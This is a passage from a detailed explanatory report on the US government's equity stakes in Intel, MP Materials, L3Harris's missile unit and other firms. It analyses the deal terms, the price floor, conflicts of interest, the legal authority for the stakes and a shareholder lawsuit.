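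Shortly before the deal, Trump had called for Tan's removal as chief executive. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026), Tan won the investment after a "charm offensive" to repair the relationship. If Trump turned against him again, the government could do little with its shares to replace the board that employs him, because Commerce would ordinarily have to vote for the directors as long as they recommended their own reelection.

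**A proposal to end work for the government.** Shareholders might ask Intel to stop making chips for the Defense Department. The board would almost certainly oppose this, and Commerce would vote no whether or not an exception applied. The exception would matter only if the board supported the proposal. Commerce could then vote against the board, but it has less than a tenth of the votes and would need many other shareholders to join it. A company can also usually turn down a contract without a shareholder vote, and the exception would not help Commerce in that case.

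The exception for proposals that harm Intel's relationship with the government is the one most open to dispute. The agreement doesn't define this "relationship", which covers dealings with any federal department. A merger might qualify if the Pentagon thought the new owner would be a less reliable supplier. Section 4.6 doesn't name anyone to decide before the vote whether the exception applies. Commerce could vote against the merger, and Intel would then have to decide whether to sue the government, which is its shareholder, customer and regulator.

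### Changing and enforcing the terms

Changes to the agreement normally need both sides' signatures. But Commerce, unlike Intel, can amend it alone "to the extent required" to comply with federal statutes that change after the signing date. An executive order or a new department policy would not be enough. If Congress passed a law requiring agencies to vote their shares independently, Commerce could rewrite its voting promise without Intel's consent. Congress could also order the shares moved into a public fund. A separate clause in the warrant allows changes to the warrant only with both parties' written consent.

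Other shareholders can't enforce Section 4.6, because the agreement gives rights only to its parties, except in its provisions on registering and reselling shares. If Commerce broke its promise by voting against the board, only Intel could sue under the contract, and it would have to do so in the federal district court in Washington or the Court of Federal Claims. Intel warned investors that enforcing a contract against the government is "inherently uncertain" because the government has defenses that a private company lacks.

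### What Intel told its investors

Intel's August 25 filing is unusually frank about the risks of a deal that the company celebrated in the attached press release. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list doesn't show that management expected them all to happen.

Intel warned that Congress, the courts or a later administration could decide that some or all of the deal was "unauthorized, void or voidable". It also warned of litigation. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) reports that a shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing the board and the Commerce Department. A hearing is due on December 10, 2026, according to Stan's *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (2026). Commerce is the only agency bound by the contract, and Intel noted that no other agency had promised to support the deal or refrain from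 challenging it.

Intel issued the stock below the market price, which immediately reduced the value of existing shareholders' holdings, and the voting promise reduced their influence over the choice of directors. Intel also gave up future grants that would have lowered its operating costs. It feared that other government bodies might follow Commerce's example and ask for shares in place of grants they had already agreed to.

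Other risks depend on how outsiders react to a government owner. In 2024, 76% of Intel's revenue came from sales outside the United States, and the company said foreign countries might apply their subsidy laws or other restrictions to it. It also thought the stake could deter potential merger partners, who would have to take on Intel's obligations to Commerce and would know that the government could use its regulatory powers to influence the deal. Because this last concern has little to do with Commerce's votes, a buyer would have reason to worry about upsetting Washington even if Commerce followed Section 4.6 exactly.

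### The stake's value and Intel's recovery

The stake was worth about $36 billion on April 24, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government, after Intel forecast stronger sales. It reached about $61 billion on June 22, when Intel closed at a record $140.94. By November 6 the share price had fallen 60% to $56.28, and the stake was worth about $24 billion. Phillips puts the paper gain on that date at $15.5 billion.

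These figures cover all 433.3 million shares, including those in escrow that the government has not yet paid for. The roughly 287 million shares that Commerce is known to have received were worth about $16 billion in November. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government earns no cash from the shares until it sells some. Even at the record price, the gain on the full stake was about $52 billion, less than the $60 billion or $70 billion that Trump told CNBC on July 2 he thought the government had made.

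Supporters can make a stronger case than the paper gain suggests. Under the old agreement, Intel would have received most of this money as grants if it met its milestones, and the government would have received no shares. By that comparison, the whole $24 billion is a gain, minus the value of the cash-flow sharing and other rights that Commerce gave up. But even if taxpayers got a good price, that doesn't show that the stake made Intel a better company.

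The government's investment coincided with several other changes at Intel. On August 18, 2025, four days before the government signed its agreement, the Japanese investment group SoftBank signed one to buy Intel shares, though it may have known that a government deal was coming. Nvidia then agreed to invest $5 billion. In its third-quarter results, Intel (2025) credited the government, Nvidia and SoftBank together with strengthening its finances. Intel also sold a majority of its Altera business that quarter. Manufacturing Dive also reports layoffs, restructuring and the repayment of $4.3 billion of debt.

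Chip stocks in general were also rising. By August 2026 Intel's shares had nearly tripled since the start of the year, while the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks the industry, had gained nearly 75%, according to Insider Monkey's *Intel (INTC) Tripled This Year*. A stake in an average chip company would therefore also have earned the government a large profit. The government's backing may have helped Intel do much better than average by reassuring investors and customers. But demand for chips to run AI was also growing fast, and Intel's data center revenue rose 78% in its latest reported quarter.

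Intel's fall in the autumn is evidence against the idea that government ownership drove its share price. The shares fell 29% on October 30, the day after Intel published its outlook for the next quarter, and fell again with other chip stocks the following week. The Commerce Department remained a shareholder throughout. The value of Nvidia's stake in Intel also fell, from about $30 billion in June to $12 billion in November, though Nvidia had none of the government's special terms.

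Isolating the effect of the stake would require knowing how Intel would have done if Commerce had paid the grants on the original schedule. Intel would have received the same $5.695 billion more slowly, provided it met the conditions, and would have issued no shares to the government. The most plausible benefits of the new deal are therefore faster payment, fewer conditions and a public sign of support, but their size can't be inferred from the share price.

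A profit also doesn't answer objections to the policy itself. In August 2026, when the stake was still worth several times what the government had agreed to pay, Scott Lincicome objected in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that it had grown into an "expansive, risky portfolio".

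## Defense, minerals and energy deals: the government as shareholder, lender and customer

Six weeks before Commerce agreed to take shares in Intel, the Defense Department signed a broader agreement with the rare-earth miner MP Materials. The department bought stock in MP, lent it money, guaranteed a price for its main product and promised to buy everything a future factory makes. In a composite deal like this, the shares may be the least important part.

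MP runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, the only large rare-earth mine and processing site in North America. Its most valuable products contain neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr), metals used in the strong magnets in electric cars, drones and fighter jets. Until 2022, MP earned more than 95% of its revenue by selling partly processed ore to an affiliate of Shenghe Resources, a Chinese company that was also one of its largest shareholders (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025, *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*). MP ended its sales to China in July 2025 to meet the terms of the new deal.

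### MP Materials: stock, a warrant and a loan

The Defense Department, which the administration has since renamed the Department of War, paid $400 million for 400,000 shares of convertible preferred stock. It can convert them at any time into 13.3 million common shares, at $30.03 each. It also received a ten-year warrant to buy another 11.2 million shares at the same price. Exercising the full warrant would cost $336 million.

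In its annual report, MP Materials (2026) gives the combined holding as 15%. Like Intel's 9.9%, this is the number of new shares divided by the number that existed before the deal. The stake is 13% if the total includes the new shares, and about 12% if it also includes the stock MP had issued by the end of April 2026. None of the preferred stock had been converted as of March 2026. If the department converted it and let the warrant lapse, it would own about 7% of the company.

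The preferred stock also protects the department if MP does badly. In a liquidation, the department gets paid before common shareholders and receives either its money plus unpaid dividends or the value of the equivalent common shares, whichever is larger. The guaranteed minimum was $420.7 million in March 2026 and was growing by about 7% a year.

The loan is for $150 million, and MP must use it to start separating samarium, another rare earth. It comes from the Office of Strategic Capital, the Pentagon's lending arm, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The firm also lists up to $350 million of further preferred stock among the department's commitments. MP doesn't have to repay the loan until 2037 and pledged no collateral for it. The interest rate is 5.38%, one percentage point above the ten-year Treasury rate at the time. MP valued the debt at $86 million in its accounts because a private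 lender would have demanded a much higher rate, so the loan includes a subsidy worth about $64 million.

MP's share price rose from $30 on July 9 to $63 on July 23. At that price the department's preferred stock and warrant would have been worth about $1.2 billion if converted and exercised, three times what it had paid two weeks earlier. But part of this gain reflected money the department itself would have to spend, because investors were valuing a company to which it had just promised years of payments as a guarantor and customer.

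### One year of the price floor

From October 2025 to the end of 2035, the department guarantees MP $110 for each kilogram of NdPr. Kannan and colleagues describe this as a "contract for difference". Every quarter, if a benchmark market price is below $110, the department pays MP the shortfall on each kilogram. If the benchmark is above $110, MP owes the department 30% of the excess, but only once its new magnet factory has reached full capacity.

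MP Materials produced 2,599 metric tons of NdPr oxide in 2025. At that output, if the benchmark price averaged $70 a kilogram, the shortfall would be $40 a kilogram and the department would owe about $104 million for the year. The table shows the same calculation at other prices, starting with the $51 that MP received in 2024.

| Benchmark price per kilogram | Shortfall or excess | Payment for the year |
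|---|---|---|
| $51 | $59 short | Department pays $153 million |
| $70 | $40 short | Department pays $104 million |
| $90 | $20 short | Department pays $52 million |
| $110 | None | None |
| $130 | $20 over | MP pays $16 million, if the factory is at full capacity |

The government therefore covers all of a price fall but gets less than a third of a price rise. Its exposure also grows with the mine's output. Kannan and colleagues estimate that a planned expansion would let MP produce more than 6,500 tons of NdPr oxide a year. At a price of $70 a kilogram, the government's annual payment on 6,500 tons would be $260 million.

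The payment depends on the benchmark, not on the price MP negotiates. If the benchmark is $70 and MP sells at $75, it still collects $40 from the department and ends up with $115. MP therefore has a reason to bargain, and the contract also requires it to make commercially reasonable efforts to get a good price.

MP can claim the payment before it has a buyer for the material. Each quarter it chooses whether to count material it has stockpiled, transferred to its own magnet business or sold to outsiders, but it can't count the same kilogram twice. In the last quarter of 2025, the first under the guarantee, it booked $51.0 million of price-floor income, mostly on NdPr in stockpiled ore concentrate.

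MP Materials booked another $42.3 million from the guarantee in the first quarter of 2026, when its revenue from customers was $90.6 million. It reported an operating loss of $24.1 million, which would have been $66.4 million without the guarantee.

These payments are large compared with the value MP first put on the guarantee. MP gave the department stock, a warrant and a loan note, which it valued at $768.6 million in total, in return for $550 million in cash. It treated the remaining $218.6 million as the value of the price floor. MP earned $93.3 million from the floor in the first two quarters. At that pace, the total would pass $218.6 million by the end of 2026, with nine years of the guarantee left. MP reached the original figure by subtraction, so it was not a forecast of payments. MP does assume in its accounts that about three-quarters of the remaining benefit will come by the end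 of 2029, presumably because it expects the market price to rise.

### A guaranteed buyer for the magnets

MP also agreed to build a second magnet factory, the 10X Facility, in Northlake, Texas. It expects to begin commissioning the plant in 2028 and eventually to make 7,000 tons of magnets there a year. It is also expanding its existing Fort Worth factory to 3,000 tons a year.

The department must buy all of the new factory's output for ten years, unless the two sides agree to sell some or all of it to commercial customers. The department pays the cost of production plus a guaranteed profit of $140 million a year, which rises 2% annually for inflation. Profit here means earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA).

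If commercial customers buy the magnets, the department gets a share of any profit above the guarantee. Suppose the factory earns $200 million in a year, ignoring inflation. MP keeps the guaranteed $140 million, the department takes the next $30 million, and they split the last $30 million equally. The department therefore receives $45 million and MP keeps $155 million. If the factory earned $90 million, the department would owe MP the $50 million shortfall.

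The department also pays some costs before the factory opens. It reimburses up to $30 million a year of engineering and start-up spending. It also covers the cost of stockpiling heavy rare earths, scarcer metals that help magnets withstand heat, with no annual limit until production begins. MP in turn promised to spend up to $600 million of its own cash on the factory and the deal's other projects.

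A supplier whose customer reimburses its costs and guarantees its profit has little reason to cut costs. The profit split gives MP some reason to do so, because it keeps half of what it earns beyond the first $30 million above the guarantee, but the split applies only to magnets it sells commercially. If the Pentagon takes the whole output, a cheaper production process would mostly save the government money.

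### Restrictions in the contracts

The department's most specific controls over MP are promises in the contracts. Without the department's agreement, MP may not:

- merge with or sell itself to a buyer from outside a list of permitted countries
- sell stock or major assets of the subsidiary responsible for the new factory
- sell assets or products that the department has identified as a national security priority
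- knowingly issue more than 14.9% of its common stock to investors from countries outside the permitted list
- sell NdPr or magnets to certain restricted buyers, or let its customers resell to them, except inside finished products

These terms give the department a say over who may own MP and who may buy from it. At Intel, Commerce can only vote its shares on such matters. The department would keep these contractual rights even if it sold every share it could get from its preferred stock and warrant. MP registered all 24.5 million of those potential shares for resale in August 2025, so a sale is possible.

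If MP broke a promise and the department didn't waive the breach, the department could end one or more of the agreements, demand early repayment of the loan or sue for damages. Ending the price floor would probably be the most serious threat, because so much of MP's income depends on it. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, the charter makes a forbidden act void.

MP in turn depends on Congress, which has not yet appropriated all the money the department needs to meet its obligations. MP warns investors that it might have to delay or cancel projects if the funds don't arrive. It also calls the department's use of the Defense Production Act, the main statute behind the deal, "unconventional". Like Intel, MP might also struggle to enforce its contract against the government, so the ten-year guarantee carries some political risk.

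### L3Harris: when the customer owns part of a bidder

L3Harris Technologies is a large defense contractor whose Missile Solutions business makes solid rocket motors, which power many American missiles. In January 2026, L3Harris (2026) announced that the Pentagon would invest $1 billion in that business to expand production. The deal closed on April 23, and the Pentagon received preferred stock that will convert automatically into common stock when the business goes public, along with warrants to buy more.

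The department invested in L3Harris's missile business, not in L3Harris itself. L3Harris plans to keep about 80% of the business after the listing, according to Washington Technology's *DOD completes $1B investment in L3Harris missile solutions unit* (2026), so the department could not outvote it. Some news coverage blurs the distinction between the business and its parent. 24/7 Wall St.'s *L3Harris (LHX) Surges 5.5% on Earnings Beat and Rare Government Equity Stake* (2026) attributed the 5.5% rise in L3Harris shares on October 29 to strong results and a government stake in the contractor.

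The listing was due in the second half of 2026. By June the business had a new name, Axyv, and L3Harris had hired JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley to organize the share sale, as BFM Bourse's *L3Harris prépare l'introduction en Bourse de sa division de missiles Axyv* reported. The Chinese financial site 中金在线 (2026) cited an unnamed source who thought the sale could raise up to $2 billion. On September 21, L3Harris was still presenting Missile Solutions as one of its segments, and there appear to be no reports of a completed listing by early December.

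The department's eventual stake depends on the listing price. If L3Harris kept exactly 80%, the public paid $2 billion for new shares, and the department's $1 billion converted at the same price, the business would be worth $15 billion. The department would own 6.7% of it before exercising any warrants.

Meanwhile, L3Harris's missile business won a $4.7 billion deal to help raise output of Patriot interceptors (Giangreco, 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*). A week later, L3Harris announced a multi-year agreement with a Navy weapons center to make components for missiles, including the Tomahawk. Both deals may have been sensible, since demand for Patriot interceptors far exceeds supply. But large orders also make a company more attractive to investors shortly before it lists, and the government, the final customer for many of the missiles,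 would share in the proceeds.

If the missile business bid $500 million for a contract that would earn it $50 million in profit, and a rival offered equally good motors for $480 million, the department would still be better off financially choosing the rival. It would save $20 million, while its share of the missile business's profit, at 6.7%, would be about $3.3 million.

The stake could influence the decision in other ways. Officials who negotiated the investment will want the listing to succeed, and the loss of a big contract just beforehand would lower the share price. Rivals must give the Pentagon confidential details of their costs and designs, and they may hesitate to do so if it owns part of a competitor. Some might decide not to bid or not to build a new factory. That would leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers even if its contracting officers never favored L3Harris.

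The usual remedy for a conflict of interest doesn't help much. An official who personally owns a contractor's stock can sell it or leave the decision to a colleague, but these shares belong to the department, so every colleague has the same conflict. The Pentagon could put the shares in one office and supplier selection in another, though both would still answer to the same secretary. (A regulator that owned shares in an AI company would face a similar problem.)

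The Pentagon was hardly a neutral customer even before 2026. Only a few American companies make large rocket motors, and the military already needed L3Harris to stay in business and expand. A grant for new factories, like the equity investment, would have given the company an advantage over its rivals. But the equity also gives the government a financial interest that lasts after the factories open. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Invest $1 Billion in L3Harris Missile Unit* (2026) described the deal as tightening the government's direct links with a major contractor.

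### Other minerals, chip and energy holdings

Agencies can negotiate much stronger shareholder rights than those Commerce has at Intel. Mayer Brown's *USG Equity in the Critical Minerals Sector* (2026) lists options including one or two board seats, an observer at board meetings, access to company information and votes alongside the common shareholders. An agency can also obtain vetoes over a merger, a stock market listing, new debt above a set limit, or dividends. Private investors often ask for the same protections, which mainly stop a company from wasting or giving away investors' money. Most of the U.S. Steel vetoes instead protect jobs, plants and domestic production.

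The table lists six other prominent deals and the terms the companies and agencies first announced. The USA Rare Earth and xLight deals began as nonbinding letters of intent, so their final terms may differ.

| Company and date | Agency | Instrument | Share | Board or veto rights announced | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Americas, lithium mining, October 2025 | Energy | Warrants with a nominal price, in the company and in its mine venture with General Motors | 5% of each | None | Changes to a $2.26 billion federal loan |
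| Trilogy Metals, copper and other minerals in Alaska, October 2025 | Defense | Common stock and warrants | About 10%, plus 7.5% through warrants | One independent director for three years | $35.6 million from the department |
| Westinghouse, nuclear reactors, October 2025 | Federal government | Right to part of future payouts | 20% of payouts above $17.5 billion | May require a stock market listing under certain conditions | Government help in financing at least $80 billion of reactors |
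| Vulcan Elements, magnets, November 2025 | Commerce and Defense | Stock for Commerce, warrants for Defense | $50 million of stock; no percentage given | None | $50 million CHIPS Act award and $620 million defense loan |
| xLight, lasers for chipmaking, December 2025 | Commerce | Equity | No percentage given | None | CHIPS Act award of up to $150 million |
| USA Rare Earth, mining and magnets, January 2026 | Commerce | Common stock and warrants | 16.1 million shares and about 17.6 million warrants | None | Proposed $277 million CHIPS Act award and $1.3 billion loan |

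Trilogy is the only one of the six where the government announced a right to choose a director. The other agencies may have obtained rights they didn't publicize, since companies often leave such details to the final contracts.

In several of these deals the government has more influence as a lender than as a shareholder. Vulcan's defense loan is more than twelve times the value of the Commerce Department's stake in the company. Lithium Americas granted the Energy Department warrants while renegotiating a loan it needed to build its mine, and the department would still be the company's main lender if it sold all the warrants. A lender can normally restrict new borrowing, demand regular reports and withhold further loan payments if the borrower breaks the loan terms.

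The Westinghouse arrangement is the furthest from ordinary ownership. The government gets nothing until it has helped arrange the reactor orders and the company has paid its owners more than $17.5 billion. If Westinghouse looks likely to be worth at least $30 billion by January 2029, the government can require it to list on the stock market. The government's interest would then become a warrant for a fifth of the company's value above $17.5 billion. If the company were worth $30 billion, the warrant would be worth $2.5 billion, or about 8% of the company. Calling this "a 20% stake in Westinghouse" therefore overstates what the government would own, though few small shareholders can force a listing.

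### Would private investors have paid?

The argument for these deals is strongest in rare earths. China mines more than 60% of the world's supply, processes over 80% and makes about 90% of high-performance magnets, according to Kannan and colleagues. Its producers have decades of experience and cheap capital. MP's costs were an estimated $50 to $60 a kilogram in 2025, and it had recently been selling NdPr for $51. An investor financing a new American mine would be betting that Chinese producers would not hold prices below the mine's costs for years.

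Molycorp, the previous operator of Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in 2015 after rare-earth prices fell. Jervois, which had a cobalt mine in Idaho, suspended operations when the cobalt price dropped, despite receiving Defense Department grants. A grant can pay for a mine but doesn't help sell its output. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy* stresses the price floor, which gives MP predictable revenue even when the market is weak.

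Private money followed quickly once the department had taken on the price risk. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs committed $1 billion in loans for the new factory, Apple signed a magnet supply agreement, and MP raised $650 million by selling stock. MP never used the banks' loan commitment. By March 2026 it had $1.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

This supports the price floor better than it supports the stock purchase. If investors were eager to buy MP's shares as soon as the government guaranteed its prices, the company may not have needed $400 million of public equity as well. The best reason for buying the shares is that the guarantee made MP's owners much richer, and taxpayers who paid for it should get part of the gain. But the stake is only about 12%, so each $100 the department pays under the price floor can add at most around $12 to the value of its holding.

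The guarantee also puts competitors at a disadvantage. When NdPr sells for $70 a kilogram, MP receives $110 and an American rival without a guarantee receives $70. Kannan and colleagues call the price floor an entry barrier, though they consider the effect muted because no other large rare-earth mine operates in the United States. They also note that MP's competitors publicly welcomed the deal and wanted more government intervention. USA Rare Earth and Vulcan have since arranged their own deals, which is fairer to them but makes a company's prospects depend increasingly on how well it negotiates with the government.

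Even if MP succeeds, the United States will still depend partly on China. Making 10,000 tons of magnets a year can take 50 to 1,000 tons of heavy rare earths such as dysprosium. Kannan and colleagues calculate that Mountain Pass could yield less than 20 tons of dysprosium, even after its expansion. Almost all the world's separated heavy rare earths come from deposits in China and Myanmar. MP hopes to make up the shortfall by recycling and processing ore from other mines, and the department has agreed to help it find supplies.

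The Pentagon now has an office, the Economic Defense Unit, to arrange deals worth up to $200 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, by a former assistant secretary of defense for industrial policy, defends equity as a way to secure supplies that markets won't finance. But it criticizes the administration for disclosing few details of how it structures the deals, and warns of favoritism and wasted money. MP is a partial exception because it is publicly listed and must describe its major contracts to investors. Private companies such as Vulcan and xLight don't have to publish comparable accounts, so taxpayers can see less of what the government has promised on their behalf.

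The government could also end up paying for longer than the contracts require. MP aims to cut its costs to $40 a kilogram, which would let it make money at today's prices without help. If it misses that target and Chinese producers keep prices low, Kannan and colleagues expect pressure on the government to extend its support beyond the first ten years. If the Defense Department refused, it might be denying aid to a company that it partly owns, that owes it $150 million and that makes magnets for its weapons.

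## Whether the government may lawfully hold these shares

The Defense Department has never publicly explained which law lets it own part of MP Materials or L3Harris's missile business, and Commerce's Intel stake raises similar doubts. Arguments about these deals often mix up three legal questions. The first is whether the agency has the power to acquire shares. The second is whether the company's directors acted wrongly in issuing them, for instance by selling them too cheaply. The third is whether officials forced the company into the deal, which could leave it open to challenge even if the agency had the power to acquire the shares and the directors acted properly.

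One lawsuit, *Paisner v. Tan*, raises all of these points about the Intel stake. No court appears to have ruled yet on the legality of any of the deals made since June 2025.

### What an agency needs before it buys shares

Unlike a private investor, a federal agency has only the powers that the Constitution or Congress gives it, so it needs a statute before it can buy shares. Congress has sometimes granted this power explicitly. The Council on Foreign Relations lists the Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration as agencies that have it, and notes that Congress also supported In-Q-Tel, a venture firm started by the CIA. Critics infer that Commerce and Defense, which have no such explicit grant, lack the authority to buy shares. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a broad power to support an industry may include buying shares in its companies.

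The agency also needs money it may lawfully spend on shares. The Constitution forbids taking money from the Treasury without an appropriation, and a federal statute limits each appropriation to the purposes Congress set for it. If Congress appropriated $100 million for grants to foundries and an agency spent $10 million of it on Harbor Castings shares, the agency would have to argue that buying shares is a permitted way of supporting foundries. These rules don't forbid minority stakes as such, and they have little bearing on the U.S. Steel share because the government paid nothing for it.

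The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 may also be an obstacle. Congress passed it after agencies set up corporations on their own authority and ran them outside normal budget controls. An agency may "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorizes it. In 1998 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the Federal Communications Commission had broken this rule by having two corporations created to run its subsidies for schools and rural clinics.

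The act probably doesn't forbid the Intel stake. Commerce bought less than a tenth of Intel, which is hard to describe as acquiring the company, and Intel makes chips for its own profit instead of running a government program. The act would be a bigger obstacle if an agency created a new corporation to manage the government's shares. But an agency that complies with the act still needs a separate law that lets it buy stock.

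### U.S. Steel: a condition on a foreign purchase

The golden share has the firmest legal basis of the major deals. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets CFIUS "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" to reduce a national security risk that a foreign purchase creates. A promise to issue a share with veto rights is an agreement in the ordinary sense. The president could also have left the sale prohibited, so allowing it on conditions looks like a milder use of the same power.

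Some of the conditions are harder to justify, because each must address a risk that comes from the purchase itself. A foreign owner might have less interest in keeping American steel plants open in a crisis, which supports the vetoes over closures. The condition on workers' base pay has weaker support, because an American owner could have cut pay just as easily as Nippon.

A challenger would struggle to get that argument heard. Section 721 shields the president's decision to block a purchase from court review and allows other challenges only in the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2014 that court ruled for Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, after President Obama ordered it to sell its wind farm projects. The court held that Ralls should have had a chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but it didn't review the president's judgment about the national security risk. Nippon,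 the most obvious challenger, accepted the conditions to complete its purchase and would risk its ownership by challenging them.

U.S. Steel's side of the deal also looks legally sound. Delaware law, which governs the company, allows a charter to give the holders of one class of stock vetoes and the right to choose a director. Nippon owns all the ordinary shares, so there were no other shareholders the new terms could harm.

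### Intel: stock in return for grants

The administration relies on the CHIPS Act to justify the Intel stake. Congress provided the money, as Paisner (2026) quotes in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, "to incentivize investment in facilities and equipment in the United States" for making semiconductors. Paisner argues that neither this act nor any other law authorizes the Commerce Department to take stock in return.

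The government's best textual argument is that the act also lets the commerce secretary enter into "other transactions" on terms the secretary considers appropriate. Commerce had already used its power to set terms in the 2024 grant agreement, where it claimed part of the cash flow from Intel's most successful projects, and stock is another way to share in a company's success. Intel had also spent more than enough on eligible projects to account for the grants, so the money arguably served its original purpose even though Commerce received shares for it.

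But the cash-flow sharing was part of the original bargain and applied only to the projects Commerce was funding. The stock gives Commerce a claim on the whole company, including businesses unrelated to the grants, and Commerce asked for it after promising the money. Fortune (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling CNBC that the government should get equity for money "already committed under the Biden administration". Commerce's newer CHIPS Act deals, such as the one with xLight, avoid this timing problem because the company knows the terms before it accepts an award, but they still depend on the same disputed power to take stock.

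### MP Materials and L3Harris: what "make provision" covers

MP Materials told investors that the Defense Department bought its stock under section 303, part of Title III of the Defense Production Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Section 303 lets the president "make provision" for buying industrial resources and "for the development of production capabilities", but it doesn't mention equity.

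Press (2026), a Harvard law student who used to advise a congressman, concludes in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* that the department's purchases are probably unlawful. Press sets out two ways to fit them into section 303. The government could say that an "industrial resource" includes services, and that raising capital by selling stock is a service needed for defense production. Or it could say that buying a miner's stock is a way of developing production capacity. The second reading is more natural, because the first treats MP as providing a service to the Pentagon by accepting its money.

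Press has two historical objections. In 1951 the phrase "make provision" appeared under a heading about purchases of raw materials, which suggests that Congress was thinking of supply contracts. Title II, a separate part of the original act, also let the government requisition property, and Press argues that much of it would have been unnecessary if "make provision" already let the government acquire interests in private companies. The second objection is weaker, because requisitioning means taking property from an unwilling owner and MP sold its stock voluntarily.

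Section 303 also normally requires the president to certify that there is a shortage, that industry won't fix it in time and that the proposed action is the most cost-effective remedy. Spending more than $50 million on one shortage requires an act of Congress. The president can waive these requirements to prevent a shortage that would severely damage national defense, and the Congressional Research Service says presidents have done so fairly often. Press found no disclosed waiver for the equity deals. The government might cite a March 2025 executive order that invoked Title III for mineral production, but that order would not support a deal for rocket motors.

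The department has also cited its power to run the Industrial Base Fund, which supports defense suppliers. In 2025 Congress gave the fund more than $8 billion, including $5 billion for "investments in critical minerals supply chains" and $600 million for investments in rocket motors. "Investments" can ordinarily mean either buying stock or paying for a new factory. In December 2025 Congress listed the forms that payments from the fund may take, and equity was not on the list. That omission is a bigger problem for the L3Harris deal, announced in January 2026, than for the MP deal, signed in July 2025. The rocket-motor money is also $400 million less than L3Harris's missile business received.

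Agencies have a better argument when they take warrants as part of a loan. A lender can normally ask for something in return when it eases a borrower's terms, which is how the Energy Department got its Lithium Americas warrants. The Defense Department's $150 million loan to MP could stand even if a court rejected the department's purchase of MP stock, because lending is an established power of its Office of Strategic Capital.

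Early in Trump's second term, the White House budget office asked Congress to give the Defense Department explicit authority to buy equity, but Congress left the language out of that year's defense bill. Press takes the request as evidence that the administration didn't think existing law was clear enough. Officials sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have, so the request isn't an admission. But the department has had plenty of time to explain its view. At a hearing, Senator Jack Reed asked Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for industrial policy, for the legal basis. Cadenazzi said that the department's lawyers had worked on justifications for Congress and that he would pass on the request again, but he wouldn't say when to expect an answer.

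### The lawsuit over Intel

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, obtained some of the company's board minutes in December 2025. On March 5, 2026, he sued Intel's directors, Lutnick, and the Commerce Department in a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026) reported that he filed it under seal in the Delaware Court of Chancery, a state court that specializes in business disputes. A public version followed six days later, with most details of the board meetings blacked out.

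On April 10 the case moved to federal court under a law that lets federal officials and agencies move suits against them out of state court. Justia's copy of the docket, *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), shows that the case went to Judge Richard Andrews in Delaware. Intel and its directors asked him on May 21 to dismiss it, and Lutnick and Commerce filed their own motion the same day. The hearing is on December 10.

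Paisner asks the court to declare the share agreement void, cancel the government's shares and warrant, and award damages. He argues that only Congress can make a federal agency part-owner of a public company. If so, the agreement was unlawful regardless of its terms. Paisner also alleges that the directors approved the agreement without a legal opinion confirming that it was lawful. He cites Intel's warning to investors that the deal might be void.

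The complaint alleges that Intel gave up stock worth $11 billion for money it had already earned or was entitled to. Contract law generally doesn't treat a promise to pay an existing debt as payment for something new. Paisner also quotes Trump's post of August 25, 2025, in which he wrote, "I PAID ZERO FOR INTEL".

This part of the complaint is overstated. By the end of June 2025, Intel had requested only $850 million of the unpaid grants as already earned. Most of the remaining $4.8 billion still depended on milestones. Intel benefited from faster payment and the end of cash-flow sharing, though these benefits may have been small compared with the price. If Intel would otherwise have received the $4.8 billion an average of two years later, getting it early was worth about $450 million at 5% interest. The shares Intel handed over at closing were worth about $7 billion at the valuation in the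 complaint.

The directors could reply that Intel might never have received the grants. The complaint itself cites reports that Lutnick had signaled he could withhold promised CHIPS Act money. But even if the directors had been certain that Commerce would never pay, they would have been selling $7 billion of stock for $5.7 billion in cash. To justify the difference, they would probably have to rely on the value of the government's goodwill, which is hard to separate from the fear of losing it. Counting relief from a risk as a benefit is also awkward when the administration created the risk.

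A weak bargain can still be lawful. Under Delaware law, the directors' judgment of what the company received for its stock is normally final unless there was fraud. To win on waste, Paisner would have to show that the exchange was so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would have accepted it. The directors also didn't need a shareholder vote. Nasdaq, where Intel is listed, generally requires one when a company privately sells 20% or more of its stock below the market price, and this deal came to 15.4% even with the warrant included.

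**Whether Intel agreed freely.** On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. They met at the White House on August 11, and Intel's board approved the deal on August 22 after three meetings in nine days. Paisner alleges that Tan had already agreed to the deal at the White House and that the board's approval was "mere window dressing". According to the complaint, the directors feared that Trump would attack them too if they refused.

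The complaint also accuses Intel's outside law firm, Skadden, of a conflict of interest. Skadden had promised $100 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported, including some work for Commerce. Paisner alleges that the board never discussed this.

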